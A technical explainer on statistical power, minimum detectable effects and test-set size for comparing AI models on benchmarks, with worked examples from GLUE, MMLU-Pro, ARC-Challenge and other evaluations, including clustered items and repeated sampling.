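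One remedy is to plan for the lower end of a 60 percent confidence interval around the pilot gain. For an observed gain of 4 points, the lower end is about 2.1 points, which is close to the true gain. For an observed gain of 2 points, it is about 0.1 points, and detecting a gain that small would take hundreds of thousands of items. Lakens notes that this correction makes the plan more conservative but not necessarily more accurate. Cook and colleagues consider pilot trials too small to show what difference is realistic, and recommend using them to estimate the other inputs to the calculation, such as d.

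### Larger differences usually mean less agreement

The formula takes Δ and d as separate inputs, but the disagreement rate d equals Δ plus twice the share of items that only the old model gets right. If that share stays the same, raising Δ by one percentage point also raises d by one percentage point.

Card and colleagues' equations also predict that agreement falls as the accuracy difference grows, by 0.47 points per extra point of difference in the GLUE equation and by 1.28 points in the SQuAD 2.0 equation. The GLUE figure is why the company's planned disagreement rose from 8 percent for a 1-point gain to 9 percent for a 3-point gain. The SQuAD figure is much less certain, because it comes from 14 pairs and its confidence interval runs from about zero to 2.6.

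Ignoring this relationship makes large differences look easier to detect than they are. The 81 percent power given earlier for a 4-point difference on 500 items assumes that agreement stays at 90 percent. Power is 77 percent if agreement falls as it did on GLUE and 71 percent if it falls as it did on SQuAD.

Keeping the correlation ρ constant doesn't solve the problem. With an old model at 88 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives a d that falls from 8.2 to 7.7 percent as the gain rises from 1 to 3 points, whereas on GLUE d rose with the gain. When trying several values of Δ, it is better to let d rise by about half a point for each extra point of difference, and to repeat the calculation with higher and lower starting values of d.

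### What other significance levels and powers cost

Changing α or the power multiplies the required test set size by nearly the same factor whatever d and Δ are, because the size is nearly proportional to (z_α/2 + z_β)². The table shows the effect for 10 percent disagreement and a 2-point accuracy difference.

| Significance level | Power | Required items | Compared with the usual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
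| Two-sided 0.05 | 80% | 1,960 | – |
| Two-sided 0.05 | 90% | 2,623 | 34% more |
| Two-sided 0.01 | 80% | 2,917 | 49% more |
| Two-sided 0.01 | 90% | 3,715 | 90% more |
| One-sided 0.05 | 80% | 1,544 | 21% fewer |
| One-sided 0.05 | 90% | 2,138 | 9% more |

Raising power from 80 to 90 percent halves the chance of missing a real difference but requires a third more items, which is often worthwhile. If the test set is already fixed, the minimum detectable effect grows instead, by the square root of the factor by which the required number of items would grow. It is 16 percent larger at 90 percent power than at 80 percent, and 22 percent larger at a significance level of 0.01 than at 0.05.

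Khan and K S use the 0.01 level for PolyRoute, so they replace the usual multiplier of 2.80 with 3.42. The minimum detectable effect among their top five systems is 3.6 points, and it would be 3.0 points at the 0.05 level. The largest gap between those systems is 2.8 points, so the test set would be too small to separate them reliably at either level.

### When a one-sided test is defensible

A one-sided test looks for a difference in one direction only. At a significance level of 0.05, this lowers the threshold for z from 1.96 to 1.64 and reduces the number of test examples needed for 80 percent power by 21 percent. The reduction comes entirely from accepting more false alarms in that direction. If two models are equally accurate, a two-sided test at 0.05 wrongly favors the new one 2.5 percent of the time, and a one-sided test at 0.05 does so 5 percent of the time. A one-sided test at 0.025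 needs as many examples as a two-sided test at 0.05.

A one-sided test is defensible if the researcher fixes the direction before seeing any results, and if a difference in the other direction, however large, would lead to the same action as no difference. A check for regressions before a release can meet both conditions, because the company ships the candidate whether it is equally good or better. A paper that proposes a new method usually can't, since its readers would want to know if the method made things worse. Lakens describes a similar case, an educational programme that might harm students.

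When both directions matter but one matters more, the researcher can split α unevenly. For example, a test that allows 4 percent for a gain and 1 percent for a loss keeps the total at 5 percent and needs about 14 percent fewer items to detect a gain than a test with an even split.

### Whether to keep the conventions

Fixed conventions prevent a researcher from choosing α after seeing the p-value. They also let readers compare results from different groups whose stakes they don't share. These are reasons to set α in advance or to agree on common values, but they don't show that 0.05 and 80 percent power are the right ones.

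Cohen proposed 80 percent power "with the hope that it will be ignored" by anyone with a better basis for choosing. Lakens argues that researchers should justify both error rates by how serious each error is. One way to do this is compromise power analysis, which takes the sample size and the effect as given and sets the two error rates in a chosen ratio. On a large test set, this usually means a smaller α. With 12,000 items, 10 percent disagreement and a 2-point difference, a test at the 0.001 level still has more than 99.9 percent power, so there is little reason to accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate. On a small test set, it can mean a larger α. B. J. Winer suggested in 1962 that levels of 0.20 or 0.30 may be more appropriate when power is low and the two errors are about equally important.

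The cost of labeling test items also affects how small a difference a study can detect. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) reports that costly human labels had limited the company's search experiments to detecting changes of 1.3 to 1.5 percent in relevance. With labels from a language model, Pinterest could afford larger samples and a more efficient sampling design, which lowered the detectable change to 0.25 percent or less. Without the more efficient design, detecting a change that small would have required samples about 30 times as large.

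A release decision shows how these costs fit together. Suppose a company wants to replace its model with a cheaper one. It believes that one candidate in five is 2 points less accurate than the current model and that the rest are equally accurate. Releasing a worse model costs $100,000, and holding back a good one costs $10,000. With a one-sided test for regressions, the expected cost of errors per candidate is

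$$0.2 \times (1-\text{power}) \times \$100{,}000 + 0.8 \times \alpha \times \$10{,}000$$

The table gives the α that minimizes this cost if the models disagree on 10 percent of items.

| Test items | Best α | Power at best α | Cost at best α | Cost at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | 93% | $3,800 | $7,600 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 96% | $1,900 | $2,800 |
| 4,000 | 4% | 99% | $560 | $590 |

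With 1,000 test items, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to hold back any candidate that scores more than about half a percentage point below the current model. This would delay nearly three in ten good candidates, but its expected loss is half that of the conventional threshold, which would miss 36 percent of the regressions. With 4,000 items, the conventional threshold is nearly optimal.

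In the table, increasing the test set from 1,000 to 2,000 items saves about $1,900, so the increase is worthwhile if each added item costs less than $1.90. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 is worthwhile only if each added item costs less than about 70 cents.

Statisticians call this kind of calculation value-of-information analysis. Cook and colleagues say it is uncommon even in medicine, and Lakens describes it as notoriously difficult. It is difficult partly because the answer depends on guesses, such as the share of bad candidates. If that share were one in twenty instead of one in five, the best α on 1,000 items would be 9 percent, with 75 percent power.

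## What existing test sets can detect

Most evaluators use an existing test set, so n is fixed before they start. If the minimum detectable effect, 2.80 × √(d/n), is larger than the smallest difference that would change a decision, the comparison will probably miss a difference of that size.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a team uses Meta's language model Llama-3-8B and would switch to another model of similar size if it scored 2 points higher on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions.

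The team first needs a value for d. Kotawala lists 192, 178 and 144 discordant items for three pairs of similar models on these questions, or 12 to 16 percent of the questions. At 15 percent, the team should expect about 176 discordant items, plenty for the normal approximation. The MDE is 2.80 × √(0.15/1172), or 3.2 points.

That is more than the 2 points the team cares about. For a true gain of 2 points, the power is 42 percent, and raising it to 80 percent would take about 2,940 questions. The MDE is also above 2 points for other guesses of d, at 2.8 points for 12 percent disagreement and 3.7 points for 20 percent. The test set would be large enough only if the two models disagreed on 6 percent of questions or fewer, and even Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version disagreed on 12 percent.

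Running 1,172 questions takes little compute, so whether to run the comparison depends on what the team would do with a non-significant result. If the team would keep the old model, it has a 58 percent chance of passing up a real 2-point gain. If it has good reason to expect a 4-point gain, the power is above 90 percent and the comparison is worth running.

For example, Google's gemma-7B correctly answered 100 questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong, while Llama-3-8B correctly answered 78 that gemma-7B got wrong. Gemma-7B's lead of 22 questions, or 1.9 points, has a p-value of 0.10. With 178 discordant items, the lead needed to be at least 28 questions to be significant. Once both models have answered, the MDE is 2.80 × √(b + c)/n, which is again 3.2 points here.

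### The GLUE tests in 2020

Card and colleagues calculated the MDE of the GLUE accuracy tests and SQuAD 2.0 against the best model of May 2020. They predicted the agreement rates from past models. The table compares these MDEs with the average gain among results that claimed a new best score. The last column gives the MDE as a fraction of the best model's error rate.

| Test set | Items | Best accuracy | MDE (points) | Average claimed gain (points) | MDE as share of remaining errors |
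|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 | 1.72 | 96% |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 | 20% |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 0.57 | 36% |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.23 | 3.89 | 15% |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 | 1.31 | 22% |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 91.6% | 0.67 | 0.97 | 8% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,847 | 91.3% | 0.68 | 1.29 | 8% |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 1% |
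| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 90.7% | 0.56 | 2.23 | 6% |

For SST-2, the same steps as in the earlier MRPC calculation give a d of 2.5 percent and an MDE of 1.04 points, close to the published 1.02. The MNLI entries are less certain because MNLI has three possible answers and the equation comes from tasks with two.

On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain is well below the minimum detectable effect (MDE). A model with a true gain of that size would have had about a 20 percent chance of a significant result on MRPC and about a 35 percent chance on SST-2.

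Early gains over weak baselines inflate the averages, which makes the larger sets look adequate by this measure. Only QNLI was large enough to detect the next gain that the regressions predicted for it, which was 0.69 points. RTE and SQuAD 2.0 fell just short. Even QQP, with 390,965 items, had an MDE of 0.11 points and a predicted gain of only 0.08. These predictions are rough, but QNLI was also the only test on which the leaderboard's best model led the next one by clearly more than the MDE.

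### How much power past claims had

Most of the papers behind these averages reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues therefore estimated how many of the papers' 57 claimed improvements came from adequately powered comparisons.

Card and colleagues used leave-one-out regression to estimate power. For each claim, they predicted the gain and the agreement rate from all the other comparisons, then calculated the power of a test on that data set to detect the predicted gain. Calculating power from the reported gain itself would only restate the p-value, since a large observed gain always makes the test look powerful.

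By this method, 26 of the 57 claims (46 percent) had at least 80 percent power. The average power was 70 percent, but a quarter of the claims had about 41 percent or less, and at least a quarter had nearly 100 percent.

They then used the predicted agreement to estimate which reported gains would have been significant. About 51 percent (29 of 57) would have been, including 21 of the 26 claims with adequate predicted power, compared with 8 of the other 31. The researchers could not run the tests because they had no item-level answers.

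The 46 percent estimate is rough and probably too high. The regression was fit to published gains, which tend to be inflated by chance, so it probably predicted gains that were too large. Removing one claim still leaves others from the same paper, often about the same model, so the prediction is not fully independent of the result. The regression's predictions are also too imprecise to make the estimate for any single claim reliable.

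The assumed agreement between the two classifiers also matters a great deal. In a separate check, Card and colleagues compared the reported gains with the MDE. About 37 percent of the gains were at least as large as the MDE at the predicted agreement, 27 percent at the lowest possible agreement and 78 percent at the highest.

### Gaps on public leaderboards

Kotawala had item-level answers, which the GLUE survey lacked. As before, a gap counts as unresolved if the test set is smaller than the N* needed to detect it.

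He first compared five open models (two versions of Llama-3-8B, two of gemma-7B, and Mistral-7B-Instruct) on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K. Sorting the 40 comparisons by the size of the gap shows where the 11 unresolved ones lie:

| Gap between the models | Comparisons | Unresolved | Median of N* divided by actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
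| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 0.15 |
| More than 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

Every gap within 2 points was unresolved and every gap above 5 points was resolved. These limits are specific to these models and test sets. For Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 3.2 points on ARC-Challenge and 3.0 on Winogrande (1,267 questions), but 0.65 on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions and on which the two models disagree less.

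He then compared each of the top ten models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard with the one ranked just below it. The table adds the MDE for each pair, calculated from the published counts.

| Neighbours, higher-ranked first | Gap (points) | Discordant items | MDE (points) | N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calme-3.2-78b, calme-3.1-78b | 1.18 | 364 | 0.44 | 1,697 |
| calme-3.1-78b, CalmeRys-78B-Orpo | 1.73 | 360 | 0.44 | 778 |
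| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo, calme-2.4-rys-78b | 0.10 | 52 | 0.17 | 34,092 |
| calme-2.4-rys-78b, Reflection-70B | 6.61 | 2,947 | 1.26 | 433 |
| Reflection-70B, Arcee-Blitz | 1.88 | 3,134 | 1.30 | 5,787 |
| Arcee-Blitz, Homer-Qwen2.5-72B | 0.08 | 2,888 | 1.25 | 2.7 million |
| Homer-Qwen2.5-72B, ultiima-72B-v1.5 | 0.91 | 594 | 0.57 | 4,628 |
| ultiima-72B-v1.5, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 1,471 | 0.89 | 13,086 |
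| Qwen2.5-72B, QwentileSwap | 0.22 | 2,427 | 1.15 | 314,370 |

Four of the nine gaps are unresolved on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. The minimum detectable effect ranges from 0.17 to 1.30 points across comparisons on these questions, so MMLU-Pro has no single detection threshold.

The models ultiima-72B-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-72B disagree on 1,471 questions, or 12.2 percent, and their accuracies differ by 0.00856. Resolving that gap would take 7.85 × 0.122/0.00856², or about 13,100 questions, close to the published 13,086. The gap is significant (p = 0.007) but unresolved, because a gap counts as resolved only when z is at least 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005.

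Kotawala acknowledges that knowing whether a single gap is resolved adds no information beyond its p-value, since both depend only on z. N* is unstable when the observed gap is close to zero. On Winogrande, for example, Mistral-7B-Instruct led Llama-3-8B by one question, 121 to 120, which gives an N* of 2.4 million. The MDE is more useful for judging a test set because it depends on how often the models disagree and hardly at all on which one won. For that pair, it is 3.4 points.

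The resampling check described earlier supports the formula used to reach these conclusions, but only for gaps of 6 to 10 points. Most gaps between neighbouring classifiers here are much smaller.

Kotawala's smaller check of frontier models started with 3,000 questions but kept only the 1,350 on which none of the four models returned an error. The gap between Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 was unresolved on those 1,350. Resolving it takes at most about 2,600 questions, so the original 3,000 would have been enough. Rerunning failed calls is much cheaper than writing new questions and avoids the risk that the dropped questions were unusual.

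### Small test sets and their published limits

A few recent benchmarks publish their own minimum detectable effects (MDEs). Khan and K S report them for PolyRoute, the message-sorting benchmark, at the 0.01 significance level. Parentheses mark the MDEs that exceed the disagreement rate.

| Test items | 3% disagreement | 6% | 12% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 (main test set) | (3.3) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
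| 156 (mixed-language messages) | (4.7) | (6.7) | 9.5 | 13.7 |
| 64 (one group of scripts) | (7.4) | (10.5) | (14.8) | 21.4 |
| 26 (one language) | (11.6) | (16.4) | (23.2) | (33.5) |

For 156 items and 12 percent disagreement, 3.42 × √(0.12/156) gives 9.5 points, as published. At the 0.05 level it would be 7.8.

The ten entries in parentheses are impossible, for the reason given earlier. The shortcut gives impossible gaps at the 0.01 level whenever the expected number of discordant items is below 11.7, compared with 7.85 at the 0.05 level. On a single language, no possible gap would give 80 percent power for a pair with 25 percent disagreement, although Khan and K S write that a 34-point gap would be needed. With 26 items, the exact test at 0.01 needs at least eight discordant items, so even a system that keeps all of the other's correct answers would need a true gain of about 37 points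 for 80 percent power. Khan and K S sensibly decline to rank systems by language.

The main test set can still separate good systems from poor ones. The 13 systems tested on it range from 61 to 97 percent accuracy, and 55 of the 78 pairs differ significantly at the 0.01 level. The largest gap that isn't significant is 4.7 percentage points.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives MDEs for an even smaller test set, with 45 scenarios. The benchmark measures whether AI agents carry out only the requests they have authority for, and each comparison is between the same model with and without extra information about authority. The MDEs are for the exact test at the 0.05 level and depend on the number of discordant scenarios.

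| Discordant scenarios | Least lopsided significant split | MDE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | none | none |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 18.5 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 26.6 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 33.3 |
| 45 | 30 to 15 | 42.4 |

With ten discordant scenarios, a split of at least 9 to 1 has an 80 percent chance of occurring only if each scenario favors the same condition with probability 0.917. The difference in accuracy is then (0.917 − 0.083) × 10/45, or 18.5 percentage points, which matches the table.

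These figures take the discordant count as known, but nobody knows it before running the models. If the extra information never does harm, the true gain has to be 17 points for six or more scenarios to change with 80 percent probability. The smallest effect a planner can count on detecting with 45 scenarios is therefore 17 points, not 12.4. Siu and colleagues also report that 127 of their 136 significant results were at least as large as the MDE. Most of the significant effects were therefore large, but this doesn't measure the power of the design, because the MDEs come from the same data as the effects.

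*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* reports MDEs of 8.3 to 10.4 points for four comparisons of frame-selection methods on the same 200 questions. By the formula, these MDEs correspond to discordant counts of about 35 to 55. Papers in this field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. At 18.5 percent disagreement, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 580 questions, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 14,500.

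The study also used the full set of 900 questions. Two ways of spacing video frames evenly both scored 46.2 percent, with 83 discordant questions in each direction. That gives an MDE of 2.80 × √166/900, or 4.0 points. Adding a transcript at the end of the prompt, with the frames unchanged, produced only 86 discordant questions and an MDE of 2.9 points. The best frame-selection method led even spacing by 1.9 points, less than either MDE, so the full set was too small to settle whether it helps.

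The researchers then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the 900 and compared their frame-selection method with even spacing on each. Their method led by 1.2 points on the full set but trailed in 35.8 percent of the subsets. The middle 95 percent of the estimated differences spanned 10.5 points. Estimates from fresh sets of 200 questions would vary about 13 percent more, because each subset makes up more than a fifth of the full set.

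### When accuracy approaches 100 percent

Two very accurate models have few discordant items, so the MDE falls as accuracy rises. But the room for improvement falls faster. If the models' correlation is 0.5, d is roughly equal to the old model's error rate. The share of its errors that a new model must remove to reach the MDE is then about

$$\frac{2.80}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where k is the number of test items the old model gets wrong. The table shows this for a test set of 2,000 items.

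| Old model's accuracy | Errors on 2,000 items | MDE (points) | Share of errors to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 90% | 200 | 1.9 | 19% |
| 95% | 100 | 1.4 | 27% |
| 98% | 40 | 0.9 | 44% |
| 99% | 20 | 0.6 | 62% |

In 2020, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) was almost the same on QNLI and SQuAD 2.0, at 0.55 and 0.56 points. To reach it, a new model had to remove 22 percent of the remaining errors on QNLI but only 6 percent on SQuAD 2.0. WNLI could detect almost no further improvement, because the best model had only eight errors left and a new model had to remove nearly all of them to reach the MDE.

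PolyRoute's best fine-tuned system makes 11 errors on 322 items. A new system would have to fix about ten of them and make no new errors to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 0.01 level.

Wrong labels make this worse, since even a perfect system is marked wrong on them. Khan and K S used a second language model to check the labels, and it disagreed with nine of the 322. Two of the best system's 11 errors are among those nine, so some of its errors may be mistakes in the labels instead.

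### When the test set is too small

**Adding items** is the most direct remedy. The team comparing models on ARC-Challenge would need about 1,770 more questions, written and checked in the same way as the originals, and would have to run the old model on them too. For SST-2, detecting the average claimed gain of 0.57 points would have required about 5,500 items, three times as many as it has. The team should fix the number before looking at the results, because adding items until the difference is significant will eventually produce a significant result even if the models are equally accurate.

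Moving to a larger test set costs less but changes what is measured. HellaSwag could detect a gap of 0.65 points between gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, but it tests sentence completion, and the team wanted to know how the models perform on science questions.

Pooling several test sets has a similar drawback. On ARC-Challenge and Winogrande together, gemma-7B is correct on 198 of the discordant questions and Llama-3-8B on 159 (p = 0.04), although neither set gives a significant result alone. The pooled result applies to a mixture of science questions and pronoun puzzles. A team that chose which sets to pool after seeing the results could easily pick a combination that favors its preferred model, so it has to choose them in advance.

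Pooling can also hide problems in the individual sets. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, a method that combined frame selection with added transcripts gained 4.7 points across three sets of 200 questions, with a p-value of 0.002. The researchers later found that two of the sets had no transcripts and that they had developed the method on the third. On 1,100 questions outside that set, the gain was 1.6 points and not significant.

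**Dropping the claim** requires no further experiments, but a real improvement may go unreported. The comparison can still be reported. Khan and K S, for example, describe four systems as statistically tied with the top one instead of ranking them. For MRPC and SST-2, Card and colleagues suggest expanding the test sets or no longer using them to compare models.

An interval gives more information than a verdict of "not significant." For gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to +4.1 points. This rules out a large loss from switching but not a gain large enough to justify it, so the team still has no clear answer.

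Kotawala recommends publishing the MDE, the number of shared items and every model's item-level marks alongside the gap. The marks take almost no effort to release, and they let the next evaluator measure d instead of guessing it.

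## Related items, repeated answers, training runs and many comparisons

The formulas for power and test-set size assume that the items are independent, that each model answers each item once, and that the evaluator makes one planned comparison between two fixed models. Evaluations often break one or more of these assumptions, which can reduce power below the planned level or raise the false-alarm rate well above 5 percent.

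### Items that come in groups

A reading-comprehension test asks several questions about each passage, and a multilingual test repeats each question in several languages. If one model happens to process a passage better than the other, it will probably win several discordant items at once. Those wins are weaker evidence than the same number of wins on unrelated items.

Let r be the correlation between the paired scores (+1, −1 or 0, as before) of two items from the same group, and m the number of items per group. Independent items would give a group's total score m times the variance of a single score. Correlated items also have covariances, which enlarge that variance by the factor

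$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

The design effect multiplies the required test-set size, and its square root multiplies the MDE. If r is 1, a group of five questions provides only as much information as one question.

Suppose a test set has 200 passages with five questions each, the models disagree on 10 percent of questions, and r is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,530 questions instead of 1,960, and the MDE with 1,000 questions rises from 2.8 to 3.8 points. The ordinary McNemar's test has a false-alarm rate of about 14 percent on this test set.

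Unequal group sizes increase the design effect. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a stroke study, uses a version of the formula that replaces m with m(1 + cv²), where cv is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. If the passages average five questions with a standard deviation of four, the design effect is 2.4 instead of 1.8.

Miller compared the naive standard error of accuracy with a clustered one, which accounts for groups of related items, for Anthropic's models on three tests.

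| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error | Naive error | Ratio | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

These ratios apply to one model's score, but comparing two models requires the design effect of the difference between their scores. This can be much smaller than the table suggests, because pairing cancels much of the effect of a hard passage. It is best estimated from both models' marks on an earlier test.

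The correction to the test itself is simple when the groups are equally large. Let b_k and c_k be the discordant counts in group k. The adjusted statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k-c_k)\right)^2}{\sum_k (b_k-c_k)^2}$$

With one item per group, the adjusted statistic equals the ordinary McNemar statistic. Suppose the new model wins 16 discordant questions and the old one wins 4. The ordinary statistic is 12²/20 = 7.2, with a p-value of 0.007. But if the 16 wins come four each from four passages and the 4 losses come from a fifth, the evidence is a 4-to-1 split among five passages. The adjusted statistic is then 12²/80 = 1.8, with a p-value of 0.18.

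For groups of unequal size, Durkalski and colleagues divide each group's b_k − c_k by the number of items in the group. This gives every group the same weight, so a passage with two questions counts as much as one with twenty. Miller's clustered formula for paired differences gives every question the same weight, which is closer to what a leaderboard reports. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* applies Durkalski's test to patients and relatives who answered several questions each. *Sample size and power for McNemar's test with clustered data* (Gonen, 2004) gives two approximations for planning a study with an adjusted test.

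### Whether a benchmark's subjects are groups

Kotawala applied the design effect to the nine neighbouring pairs on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, with the benchmark's 14 subjects as groups. The groups average 859 questions, so even a tiny correlation matters. The median r was 0.001, and the median design effect was 1.88. Two pairs changed from resolved to unresolved, which raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six of the nine:

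| Pair | Gap (points) | r | Design effect | N*, independent questions | N*, subjects as groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calme-2.4-rys-78b, Reflection-70B | 6.61 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 433 | 13,621 |
| Reflection-70B, Arcee-Blitz | 1.88 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 5,787 | 39,009 |

In the first row, the 12,032 questions count as only about 380 independent ones. More questions on the same subjects would hardly help, because 14 subjects with a correlation of 0.036 can never be equivalent to more than 14/0.036, or about 390, independent questions, and the pair needs 433. The figure of 13,621 therefore assumes that the extra questions come from new subjects, bringing the total to 16 subjects.

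Whether this correction is right depends on what the comparison is supposed to show. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason to adjust. When researchers collect data by sampling, the adjustment is right if they sampled the groups first, so that some groups in the population are missing from the data.

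Their simulation shows that adjusting for clustering unnecessarily can make standard errors much too large. They built a population of 10 million people in 100 groups, with a treatment that helped in half the groups and harmed equally in the other half. They then repeatedly drew a random 1 percent of the people, so every group was in every sample. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true average effect 95 percent of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals contained the true effect every time. If the 100 groups had been a sample from 1,000, the clustered error would have been the right one. The data look the same in both cases, so you can't choose between the two errors from the data alone.

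MMLU-Pro's makers chose its 14 subjects, and every subject is in the test. If the claim is that one model is more accurate on questions of this kind, in these subjects and proportions, the subjects are fixed and the correction is unwarranted. Fixed subjects multiply the variance by 1 − r, a reduction of at most 4 percent here. *Design effect in multicenter studies* shows that the design effect is also below one in clinical trials where every hospital gives both treatments.

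The correction is appropriate for a broader claim, such as that one model knows more about academic subjects in general. Fourteen hand-picked subjects are weak evidence for such a claim, and a large design effect correctly reflects this. Reflection-70B trails calme-2.4-rys-78b by different amounts in different subjects, so its deficit in a fifteenth subject is hard to predict.

Kotawala checked the result by resampling the subjects, which gave five or six unresolved pairs in 99.9 percent of trials, and by dropping each subject in turn, which gave the same range. Both checks assume the subjects are a sample. The count changes more with the choice of groups. Fourteen random groups gave four unresolved pairs, subjects split into halves gave five, and four groups based on how many of the ten models answered each question correctly gave all nine. That last figure has no useful interpretation because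 difficulty levels are not sampled from a population of levels.

Four of nine is the better count for most readers of the leaderboard. But an evaluator should correct for passages in DROP, because the 588 passages are of no particular interest and a new version of the test would use others.

### Models that answer differently each time

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. McNemar's test on one answer per item is still valid, because d already includes this randomness. But the randomness increases d, which lowers the power.

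If a model gets a particular item right with probability x, two runs of the model disagree on that item with probability 2x(1 − x). If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, the two runs would disagree on a third of the items on average.

Miller splits the variance of a model's mark into two parts. If x is the model's probability of answering an item correctly, the first part is the variance of x, which reflects differences in difficulty between items, and the second is the average of x(1 − x), which reflects the randomness of the model's answers to a single item. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6. Averaging the marks of K answers per item divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. With evenly spread x, two answers per item reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than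 two thirds.

For a comparison, the MDE is

$$\text{MDE} \approx 2.80\,\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}{n}}$$

where ω² is the variance of the difference between the two models' values of x, and σ² is each model's average x(1 − x). Miller's example has 198 items, σ² of 1/6 for both models and ω² of 1/9. Going from one answer to ten cuts the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 points. As an earlier section explained, Miller's assumptions actually give an ω² of 1/12. With that value, the MDE falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points:

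| Answers per item | Answers per model | MDE (points) | Items with one answer each that give the same MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 12.9 | 198 |
| 2 | 396 | 10.0 | 330 |
| 4 | 792 | 8.1 | 495 |
| 10 | 1,980 | 6.8 | 707 |
| No limit | – | 5.7 | 990 |

Adding new items reduces the MDE with far fewer answers than collecting more answers to existing items. Ten answers to each of 198 items give the same MDE as one answer to each of 707 items, but require almost three times as many answers. Repeating answers makes sense when good items are scarce or expensive, as they are for tests that need expert writers.

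An evaluator can predict the benefit by running each model twice. If the models disagree with themselves on shares s_A and s_B of the items, the variance of the difference with K answers is

$$d - \Delta^2 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)\frac{s_A+s_B}{2}$$

If two models disagree on 12 percent of items and each model's repeated answers disagree on 8 percent, using five answers per item reduces the variance from about 12 to 5.6 percent and the MDE by about a third.

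Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from the choice of questions and from randomness in the answers for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The randomness usually contributed more. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the randomness, so averaging many answers would more than halve the MDE. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Wang estimated that a difference between two typical models must reach about 8 points to be significant with one answer per problem, and 2 to 4 points with averaging. For 80 percent power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times these thresholds.

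Wang also found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' marks, which agrees with the default suggested earlier for models from different makers.

### Why McNemar's test doesn't work on average marks

With ten answers per item, a model might score 0.7 on an item and another model 0.4. Neither is simply right or wrong, so the item doesn't belong in any cell of the two-by-two table. The replacement is a paired test on the averages. For each item, subtract one model's average mark from the other's, and then divide the mean of these differences by its standard error:

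$$z = \frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the n differences. With one answer per item, this is almost identical to McNemar's z, except that it uses s_D² = d − Δ² where McNemar's statistic uses d.

Counting all 1,980 pairs of answers as separate items makes McNemar's test invalid, because the ten answers to each item form a group. In the example, r is 0.2 and the design effect is 2.8, so the false-alarm rate would be about 24 percent. Taking a majority vote among the ten answers gives a valid test, but it compares two voting systems, whose accuracies can be quite different from those of the models that users will run.

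Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, doesn't help either. Suppose x is evenly spread between 0 and 1 on true-or-false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so x becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the earlier total from the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. Wang observed this on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. Most of the variance came from the randomness of the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total was about the same. Miller recommends not lowering the temperature unless the lower setting is the one of interest. On multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, the evaluator can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which is equivalent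 to averaging over unlimited answers.

### Comparing methods instead of models

McNemar's test ignores variation between training runs, so a method that produced the better model once might not do so again.

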